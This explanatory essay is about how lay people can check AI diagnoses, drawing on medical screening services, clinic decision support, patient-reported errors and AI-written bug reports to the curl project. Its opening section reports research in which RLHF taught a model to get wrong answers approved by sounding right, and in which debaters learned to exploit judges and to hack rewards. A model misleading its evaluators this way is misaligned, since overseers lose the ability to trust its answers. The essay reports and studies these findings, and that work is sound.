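Training can make it harder for non-experts to judge an AI system's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones that sound right, the model can earn higher ratings just by sounding right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary RLHF can unintentionally make a model's errors harder for people to catch. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but reviewers who were no less able than before approved its wrong answers more often. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

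Khan and colleagues saw a related effect when they selected the most persuasive arguments instead of training the model. Judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues found a much weaker benefit from stronger debaters, and hardly any when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

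Results from training models by debate are mixed so far. According to Carro and colleagues, debate training improved accuracy on mathematics problems in one 2026 experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) than training on an AI's feedback. The judges in both experiments were language models too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

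Because of what Wen's experiment found, the software company should train the next version on the laboratory's reports rather than the assistant's approvals. Training on the approvals would reward diagnoses that look right to someone who can't judge a mole.

### Disputes that a lay person can settle

Whether these methods help with a given diagnosis depends on where the argument ends up.

| Point in dispute | What settles it | Can the clinic assistant settle it? |
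|---|---|---|
| Is the old entry about this mole? | Reading the record | Yes |
| Did the patient have the test that the AI cites? | Searching the record | Yes |
| Has the mole grown? | A ruler and an earlier measurement or photograph | Usually |
| Is the pigment network irregular? | A trained eye | No |
| Is this much irregularity normal in a harmless mole? | Experience of many moles | No |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | A biopsy and a laboratory | No, but the assistant can read the report |
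| Does the proposed fix stop the program crashing? | Running the program | Yes |

Many diagnoses involve both facts that a non-expert can check and judgments that require expertise. In the Boston case, anyone with access to the records could have confirmed that the patient had a history of lupus, but deciding whether lupus had inflamed the heart took a physician and further tests. In the trial in Pakistan, an opposing AI could have pointed out the invented electromyogram to almost anyone.

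Establishing a fact doesn't always settle the diagnosis. Once the assistant finds that the old entry is about the left arm, one of the AI's two reasons no longer holds, but the mole could still be harmless. The assistant therefore has good grounds to refer the patient but no grounds to record a diagnosis of melanoma.

An AI arguing for a wrong diagnosis also does best on points the judge can't check. After losing the point about the arm, the first AI would argue that the mole's network is regular, the second would call it irregular, and the assistant would have to choose between two confident descriptions of the same picture. Showing similar images or a heat map is unlikely to help the assistant choose correctly, since lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment followed the AI more when given these aids, even when it was wrong. A sensible rule would be for the assistant to decide only the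 points they can settle by checking a record, measuring with a ruler or asking the patient, and to refer the patient to a dermatologist if the two systems still disagree about what the picture shows.

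## Diagnostic AI used where no specialist is present

In some health services, an operator takes an image, the AI gives a result, and a rule written in advance determines what happens to the patient. The operator isn't asked to settle disputes about the diagnosis, so if the service is safe, its safety can't come from the operator's judgment of the diagnosis. Three services of this kind have been studied in some depth: screening for diabetic eye disease, reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and ultrasound by beginners.

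### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the image.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. The operators were existing staff who confirmed that they had never photographed an eye. They had four hours of training in taking the pictures, improving poor ones and submitting them to the software.

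The operator takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough, and if they aren't, the operator tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the operator puts in drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. Once the photographs pass, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. About 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

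Three experienced readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin made the diagnoses used to check the software. They graded wider and more detailed pictures of the same eyes, taken by certified photographers, without seeing the software's results. The software's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged, was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

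IDx, which makes the system and was founded by Abràmoff, paid for the trial. However, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from it until the trial ended.

An operator could add little by overriding these results. The software reported disease in 238 people and was right about 173 of them. It cleared 581 people and was right about 556. To correct more errors than they introduced, an operator would have to be more than about 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong "disease" result as a right one, and more than about 22 times as likely for a "no disease" result. The trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, so in an ordinary clinic the first ratio would be lower and the second higher.

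An operator has little reason to override a "disease" result, because it sends the patient to an eye specialist, who will discover any mistake. No specialist would check the results of the 25 people whose disease the software missed, and their next screening would normally be a year later. The software did flag all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, so the people it missed were mostly at an earlier stage.

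Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly, judged by a similar standard, found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases of the disease. Patients who would otherwise not be examined have even more to gain from diagnostic AI than those who would see a specialist.

The system is now called LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, and accepts legal liability by contract. Rivals have followed, including AEYE-DS, for which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues reported three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients in all in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (August 2026). Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

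### When the operator can't get a usable picture

The ten American practices had new equipment and support from a trial team. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses doing the same tasks at 11 busier clinics in Thailand. The country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures away to be read. Google installed a system that could read them in under ten minutes.

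MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Some nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Clinics also had to send the pictures over slow internet connections, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

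This rejection rate isn't directly comparable with the 4% of patients who got no result from IDx-DR, because that figure was measured after up to six attempts per patient. But the Thai nurses needed a darker room, more time and a better connection, not an eye specialist's knowledge.

The rule for rejected pictures sent those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see nothing wrong in the picture. The researchers then changed the rule so that eye specialists would look at the rejected pictures along with the patient's records and decide whether the journey was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

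In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose pictures the software could not read had the disease (30%), compared with 24% of those who got a result. Sending those 33 people home without a review would have been unsafe. Cloudy lenses, which are common in older people, make the retina hard to photograph but do not protect it from disease. An operator therefore has to understand that a patient who gets no result may still have the disease.

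The nurses also had some ability to judge the pictures. One told Beede and colleagues that she could tell when an eye was not normal but didn't know what to call it. This isn't enough to grade the disease, but it might be enough for referral, where a reviewer only has to doubt wrong results more often than right ones. Nobody measured whether the nurses doubted results in this way. Some nurses hoped to use the software's results to support their own assessments and persuade doctors who dismissed them.

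Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study in which the software gave its recommendation on the spot, with no specialist in the room. Regional retina specialists then checked every picture as a safety measure. Among 7,651 patients, the software was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable pictures or poor vision. Because specialists reviewed every case, the study is evidence that the software is accurate, but not that leaving specialists out is safe.

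### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes often screen people in places with an X-ray machine but no radiologist. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when programmes screen people aged 15 or over. It made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Programmes in many countries now use such software, some with portable X-ray machines that a team can carry to a village.

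The software gives each X-ray a score for how likely it is to show tuberculosis. The programme chooses a threshold in advance, and anyone whose X-ray scores above it gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test that looks for the bacteria's DNA. The X-ray score therefore only determines who is tested.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis, with software that flags 90% of those who have it and clears 70% of those who don't. These rates are the minimum the WHO wants from a test used in this way. The software flags 18 people with tuberculosis and 294 without it, and misses two who have the disease. The laboratory then has 312 samples to test instead of 1,000.

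Only about 6% of the people the software flags have tuberculosis. A health worker who saw one negative laboratory result after another might decide that the software was unreliable and stop collecting samples from flagged people who looked healthy. But screening is meant to find people who don't yet look ill, so the worker does more good by collecting a sample from everyone the software flags than by judging whom to test.

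In the largest early comparison, Qin and colleagues (2021) ran five commercial programs on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people who attended screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists who read the same X-rays. The programs could have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding more than 90% of the people with tuberculosis.

Choosing the threshold takes more knowledge than applying it. A score of 50 from one company's software doesn't mean the same as 50 from another's, and an update can change the scores. A health programme with few laboratory tests may also need a higher threshold than one with plenty. Experts have to compare scores with laboratory results from local patients and decide how many missed cases are acceptable, but they do this once for thousands of patients, before the radiographer takes the first X-ray.

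### Ultrasound by beginners

Ultrasound normally requires more skill from the operator than an X-ray does, because a small movement of the probe changes the picture. AI can help a beginner position the probe so that an expert can read the scan later, or it can read the scan itself.

In a study by Narang and colleagues (2021), eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software told them how to move the probe. Cardiologists later judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and pumping of the heart's main chamber and to look for fluid around the heart. The FDA had authorised the software in 2020.

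*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial that also had nurses without ultrasound experience scan 240 patients. Of the clips that the software started recording by itself, 99.7% were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of those that a nurse started by hand. The nurses presumably recorded by hand when the software could not find a good view, so the gap doesn't mean that they were careless. It suggests that the software was very good at recognising a usable clip, which is the judgment about the picture that a beginner would find hardest.

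In both of these heart studies, the nurse and the software collected the evidence and a cardiologist made the diagnosis. Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, tested a handheld device that itself estimates how far along a pregnancy is. Midwives and doctors need this estimate to decide, for example, whether labour is dangerously early.

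The operators had one day of training, half of it spent practising on patients. They measured the abdomen with a tape, entered the measurement, and drew the probe across the abdomen in ten-second sweeps. The device showed an animation of how to move the probe but no ultrasound image. If the quality of a sweep was too low, the operator had to repeat it.

The study enrolled 400 pregnant women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. An early scan had already dated each pregnancy. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the beginners' estimates of gestational age were wrong by an average of 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for qualified sonographers using high-quality machines.

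AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a similar test, by Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues, that suggests what training contributes. Operators in Chicago had a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration, and the software rejected 7.9% of their sweeps. Operators in Nairobi had six hours of hands-on training, and the software rejected 1.8% of theirs. Its average error was about the same in both cities, at 4.1 and 4.3 days. Only five operators took part, so the difference in rejections may have other causes. But the results would fit with training improving the pictures and the software's own check keeping the bad ones out.

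Neither study establishes how well this works in routine care. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* cites an analysis of 17 studies of AI pregnancy dating, only one of which came from a low- or middle-income country. The protocol *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a plan for midwives to test another such device on 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

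### The operator's share of the work

Across the three services, the operators' tasks are much the same.

| Task | Eye screening | Tuberculosis X-rays | Pregnancy dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a usable image | Two photographs of each eye, with drops if needed | One chest X-ray | Ten-second sweeps across the abdomen |
| Match it to the right person, and check that the system is meant for them | An adult with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Aged 15 or over | Pregnant with one baby |
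| Follow the rule | Refer if the software finds disease, otherwise screen again in a year | Test sputum if the score is above the threshold | Use the estimate to plan care |
| Notice that there is no result | Retake, then refer | Retake | Repeat the sweep |

The first and last rows are input checks, and the software does much of the checking itself. Following the rule is carrying. Evaluation happened earlier, when researchers measured how often the software was wrong by comparing its results with those of a reading centre, a laboratory or an early scan. The people who wrote the rules then decided that this error rate was acceptable for the purpose.

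Validation in advance can replace case-by-case review only for the kind of patient in the validation study, so the eligibility checks in the second row of the table matter more than they seem to. The operator can make most of them, such as whether the patient has diabetes or is at least 15, by asking the patient or looking at the record. But the IDx-DR trial also excluded people with blurred vision or persistent vision loss, and an operator who hurried through the form could easily screen someone who should have gone straight to a specialist.

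This problem is harder in pregnancy dating. Stringer and colleagues excluded women who were carrying twins or whose baby had a known major abnormality, which was possible because sonographers had already scanned everyone. A clinic that buys the device because it has no sonographer will often not know whether a woman belongs to either group. A trained person would see a second baby on the screen, but the device's operator has no picture to check.

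Specialists also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. In the IDx-DR trial, the software did not flag six people who had a feature of the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma, another cause of blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The software was built to find only retinopathy, so it was right by its own standard. "No disease detected" therefore does not mean that a patient's eyes are healthy, and the operator is best placed to correct a patient who thinks it does.

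### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians instead make the diagnosis themselves, and a language model looks for mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who in Kenya have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. They have far more training than the clinic assistant in the mole example, but they usually have no senior doctor to ask.

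The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinical officer types. It sends the notes to GPT-4o at fixed points, such as after the diagnosis. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice that the officer may open or ignore, and a red one blocks the screen until the officer has read the advice. The officer still makes every decision. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

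*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

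Penda and OpenAI ran that study themselves. Researchers at a Kenyan medical institute then led a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), with some of Penda's staff as co-authors. The researchers gave the tool to about half of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and followed their patients for 14 days. A panel of experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed.

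Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little or not at all, and a large benefit within two weeks is unlikely.

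The officers' records did improve. In an expert review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the diagnosis was judged appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the officer had the tool, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But the AI had prompted the officers to complete the notes that the experts read, and fuller notes make a diagnosis look better supported, so some of the gain could come from the notes rather than from better care. It is also possible that care improved but the patients would have recovered anyway, as most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever or a cough do.

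The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Like the physicians who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, the officers made more errors by neglecting good advice than they could have made by accepting bad advice.

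An alert is most useful when the clinician can follow it up. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI had only the notes, and a lay person would not have known what to listen for.

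One anecdote can't outweigh the trial, but it shows why measuring 14-day treatment failure might miss some of the benefit. A child sent home with an undetected heart defect might seem well two weeks later. Simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

### What the field studies leave untested

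The services that work without a specialist's judgment mostly answer a yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold or estimate a single number. Cases like an unexplained fever or the Boston patient's lupus don't fit that pattern, because nobody could have written a rule in advance for every possible diagnosis. Penda's tool handles open-ended cases, but someone with medical training makes the decisions.

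Few studies compare the same AI with and without its operator, so the operator's effect has hardly been measured. The Penda trial measured the AI's effect instead, by comparing clinicians with and without it. A screening service could test whether operators improve or worsen results by having the software send referral letters automatically in some clinics and letting staff decide in others. It would need to follow up everyone, including the people the software had cleared.

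Even the task of passing on the AI's result is largely untested. In the IDx-DR trial, the results went straight to a research contractor, and the clinic staff never saw them. Stringer's operators used a version of the software that didn't display the estimate. These were good precautions against bias, but they meant that the studies measured how well beginners take images. The studies did not measure how often a busy clinic files a result under the wrong name, or how many patients with a "disease" result reach a specialist.

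Accurate diagnoses also don't guarantee that patients benefit. Eye-screening programmes aim to prevent blindness, but measuring whether they do takes years, and a correct result doesn't help a patient who can't afford treatment. At Penda, better decisions on paper did not produce a clear difference in how patients fared.

### Who would notice a change

A validation study measures accuracy with the patients and equipment of its own time. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 97% in a laboratory test of a nearly identical version, but 87% in the ten practices. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to pictures taken by newly trained staff and partly to a stricter standard for the correct diagnosis. They could detect it only because a reading centre, which an ordinary clinic doesn't have, had examined every patient.

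Suppose a practice screens 1,000 people a year, of whom 200 have retinopathy, with software as accurate as IDx-DR. The software refers about 248 of them and misses 26 who have the disease. The practice then buys a different camera, and the software's sensitivity falls to 70% while its specificity stays the same. The software now refers 214 people and misses 60 who have the disease. The operator sees slightly fewer referrals, good pictures and no error messages.

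The specialists who receive the referrals would not notice much of a change either, because the share of referred people who have the disease falls only from 70% to 65%. The extra 34 people whom the software wrongly cleared remain undiagnosed until their sight gets worse or a later screening finds the damage.

A large enough random audit of the cleared patients would reveal the problem. About 3.5% of them had the disease before the new camera and 7.6% have it afterwards. An audit of 100 people would find three or four cases before the change and seven or eight after it, a difference that could easily be chance. A single practice would need to audit several hundred people, so the audit is better suited to a national programme or a manufacturer that can pool results from many clinics.

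Different people would notice different changes. If a lamp fails or a lens is scratched, the software will reject more pictures, and the operator will notice first. If the clinic starts to see a new kind of patient, such as people already in hospital for their diabetes, staff can report the change, but finding out whether the software is still accurate requires a study. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes one such study, at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany. If the manufacturer updates the software, the clinic may not know unless its contract requires notice.

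Whoever checks the AI also has to keep the grading standard fixed. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* notes that in a Dutch study, the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading scheme used as the reference. A programme that switched schemes between two audits could see a decline where there was none, or miss a real one. It could guard against this by keeping a set of old images with agreed grades and testing every new version of the software on them before any clinic uses it. A new camera would require new images, with each patient photographed on both the old camera and the new one.

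## When lay people bring AI diagnoses to experts

Staff in a screening programme follow a rule for handling each AI result. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has no such rule and decides alone whether to mention the answer to a doctor. If the patient does mention it, the doctor evaluates the diagnosis, so the patient doesn't have to.

A lay person who brings an AI diagnosis to a doctor can help by raising a possibility the doctor had missed. This takes no medical knowledge, because the chatbot supplies the idea and the doctor tests it. The lay person can also check the AI, which requires information the AI lacks. For example, they might notice that its diagnosis relies on a symptom the patient never had.

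### A boy's diagnosis and a man's poisoning

In 2023 the American television programme Today reported on a boy whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors in three years because of chronic pain. She typed the notes on his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon looked at the scan and agreed. The mother could not have judged the scan herself, but she had the notes and kept asking until she had a possible diagnosis that a specialist could check against the existing images.

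The best-known harm is a case of bromide poisoning published in a medical journal in August 2025. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet, then spent three months consuming sodium bromide he had bought online. He arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, he had wanted to avoid table salt. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the healthy range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

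The man acted on his own on advice about his diet, not on a diagnosis. He told his doctors how it had started only after they had brought his psychosis under control. His case shows what can happen when someone doesn't take an AI's answer to an expert. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because the doctors never saw the conversation and can't be sure what he asked or what ChatGPT replied.

### Why these stories give no rates

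KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. That is more than 80 million people. If chatbots led one in 100,000 of them to a diagnosis that doctors had missed, and seriously harmed another one in 100,000, there would be over 800 cases of each every year. Journalists could report two of each every day, even if one were ten times as common as the other, so we can't tell from news stories whether chatbots help more often than they harm.

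Most of the cases needed to work out a rate never reach a newspaper or a journal. These include cases where a chatbot correctly suggested a cold, where the doctor had already thought of the right answer, or where a wrong suggestion led only to an unnecessary scan. In many cases, no clinician hears about the advice. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* cites a KFF finding that about 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional.

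### How often patients bring AI to an appointment

Surveys give a rough idea of how often patients bring AI-generated information to doctors, though companies that sell services to doctors or patients ran several of them. Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 42% of patients, and 81% of those aged 18 to 24, frequently bring such information to appointments. But Sermo's *Talking to patients about AI symptom checkers in healthcare* describes a poll about these tools in which 47% of physicians said this rarely or never happens.

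Part of the gap may exist because patients don't say where their ideas came from. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that one in five hide their AI use. "AI-generated information" also covers much more than diagnoses. Among Americans who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, Gallup found that 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% had asked about physical symptoms, and 38% had researched a diagnosis or condition.

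Zocdoc, an appointment-booking service, commissioned a survey of 1,186 US adults and 1,000 healthcare providers in February 2026. HealthExec reports that 77% of the providers got more thoughtful questions from patients who used AI. But 83% had had to correct AI misinformation during a visit, and 63% said this made appointments longer. The 83% includes every provider who had corrected misinformation at least once, so it doesn't measure how often AI diagnoses are wrong.

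Columbia DBMI describes talking patients out of an answer they already believe as a second job for the doctor, on top of finding out what is wrong. Almost half of the doctors in an American Medical Association survey were firmly against patients using AI to make sense of radiology or pathology results with no physician involved, although 81% of physicians now use AI in their own practices, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

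These surveys collect opinions and memories, so they can't show whether patients who consult a chatbot end up with the right diagnosis more often. A trial could show this if researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the patients to consult a chatbot before their appointment.

Even a low success rate might be acceptable in medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients each mention a chatbot's suggestion and that discussing each one takes three minutes, for a total of 50 hours. If the suggestions lead doctors to 20 diagnoses they would otherwise have missed, that is two and a half hours of conversation per diagnosis. This seems a good use of time, but the calculation leaves out unnecessary tests and doctors being misled by wrong suggestions, either of which could matter more than the time spent talking.

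### What patients catch without an AI

Patients can also check the information that goes into a diagnosis, though the best evidence on this doesn't involve chatbots. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their clinicians' visit notes. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21.1%) reported finding a mistake, not counting spelling. About 42% of those, or roughly one in eleven of all the readers, called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

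The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The table's last column is an interpretation of how the patient could have known.

| What was wrong in the note | Share of descriptions | Example | How the patient could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 27.5% | Lung cancer that the patient had never had | Knew their own history |
| Medical history | 23.9% | No hand pain, for a pianist who had come about hand pain | Remembered the visit |
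| Medication or allergy | 14.0% | No mention of a severe allergy, before an operation | Had lived through the reaction |
| Tests and results | 8.4% | Two cancerous lymph nodes in a summary, three in the full report | Compared two documents |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | An examination that never took place | Was in the room |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | A woman described as a man who binge drinks | Recognised a stranger's record |
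| Left or right | 3.4% | The wrong eye listed for surgery | Knew which eye |

Hardly any of this takes medical training. Even most of the examples of wrong diagnoses concern conditions that patients already knew they did or didn't have. One patient's early breast cancer, abbreviated DCIS, appeared in the notes as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent condolences. These patients were using experience-based expertise in their own lives, as the Cumbrian farmers did with their sheep.

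The lymph-node error is a little different because the patient found it by reading two documents that were also available to the physician, who had read only the summary. The correction changed the treatment plan.

Some knowledge seems to help. About 31% of the readers who worked in health care had found a mistake, compared with 19% of the others. Patients who had read four or more notes were also more likely to have found a mistake than those who had read one (27% against 10%), as one would expect if each note is another chance to find one.

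Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the records, and some may have been disagreements with the doctor. Only 22% of the invited patients responded, and most were white and well educated. In other surveys, a smaller share of patients reported mistakes. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information to Identify* gives 12.4% of 210 patients, and *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a study in which 17% of 8,648 patients and parents found an error. None of these figures measures the share of mistakes that patients catch, because nobody searched the notes for mistakes the patients had missed.

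Finding a mistake also helps only if someone acts on it. In the study of 8,648 patients and parents, just over half of the parents who found an error in their child's record reported it. Some patients in Bell's study reported errors repeatedly without result.

### AI-written bug reports at curl

AI diagnoses should be easier to check in software, since a programmer can often reproduce the fault. The free program curl transfers data over the internet and is used in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures about people who report security flaws, or vulnerabilities, in it.

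In 2019 curl began paying rewards for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). But only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop", his term for junk that a person had got from an AI and sent on. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for 30 minutes to three hours, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. With 5% of reports genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each vulnerability it found.

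Stenberg tried to make the reporters check more. He added a form asking them to declare AI use. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. curl ended the reward scheme in January 2026.

Then the reports got better. In March the project went back to taking reports through the website HackerOne, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by April. Between 15% and 16% of reports now described genuine vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the AI reports began, even though almost every reporter was using AI. Removing the reward may have discouraged people who were only after money. Better AI probably mattered more, since developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg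 they saw the same trend.

The better reports created more work. In May 2026 curl was getting more than one a day, compared with about two a week in the first half of 2025, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* and the other posts collected with it. If each report still took between 1.5 and 12 hours, the time needed to find one vulnerability had fallen to between 10 and 80 hours. But the weekly total had risen from between 3 and 24 hours to at least 10 and possibly more than 80, and Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

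curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, a pause that Stenberg (2026) had announced in June in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers enjoyed the break, but they could not refuse reports permanently. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would bring its next release forward because someone had reported a serious flaw. The project had last published one that serious in 2023.

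### What reproducing a fault leaves open

Running a program can show that it has a fault, but not how serious the fault is. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities, many with files that reproduced the fault. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. One had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described.

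The AI was therefore right that something was wrong in 41 of 45 cases (91%), and right that the problem was a vulnerability in 5 (11%). Stenberg adds that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Many AI findings involve combinations of options that nobody would use in practice, and only someone who knows how people use curl can recognize this.

A lay reporter who reproduces a vulnerability saves the maintainer only the work of confirming it. The maintainer still has to write the fix, work out when the vulnerability appeared and publish a warning.

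A doctor who receives a chatbot's suggestion has a similar problem. A scan can confirm a small cyst, for example, but someone with medical training has to decide whether the cyst explains the patient's pain. The doctor also can't rerun the illness with one thing changed, as a programmer can rerun a crash.

### What useful carriers did

The most quoted success involves Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, wrote in December 2025 that a user whose copy kept crashing had asked an AI to write a script that decoded the crash files and looked for the cause. The user first told the developers in their chat room that AI had done the analysis and asked whether they would accept it. Hashimoto read one report, was impressed and asked for the rest. The reports led to fixes for four real crashes.

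Hashimoto also wrote that the user knew nothing about Zig, the language Ghostty is written in, or about programming for Apple's computers. The user replied that they had experience with both and that the work was "not all AI". Hashimoto apologised for the misunderstanding. The case is therefore poor evidence that someone with no expertise can diagnose crashes with AI, but a good example of how to bring a diagnosis to an expert.

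The user had experienced real crashes. Stenberg notes that an AI searching source code mostly finds problems no user has ever had. A fault that has happened to someone is therefore more likely to matter. The crash files also gave the developers evidence they had lacked. Someone who only asks a chatbot to find bugs in curl adds little, because the maintainers can do that themselves. Stenberg says AI tools the maintainers already knew about had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year.

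People who bring an AI diagnosis to an expert often obscure what they observed with the AI's interpretation of it. Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), complains that people pass a problem they have seen through an AI and submit the result, including confident guesses about the cause. He wants only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error message. Bean and colleagues found that information also gets lost between people and chatbots in medicine. A patient who already believes the chatbot's diagnosis may describe only the symptoms that fit. In the Columbia DBMI article, Orson Xu similarly advises patients to arrive with what they noticed, what they learned, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask.

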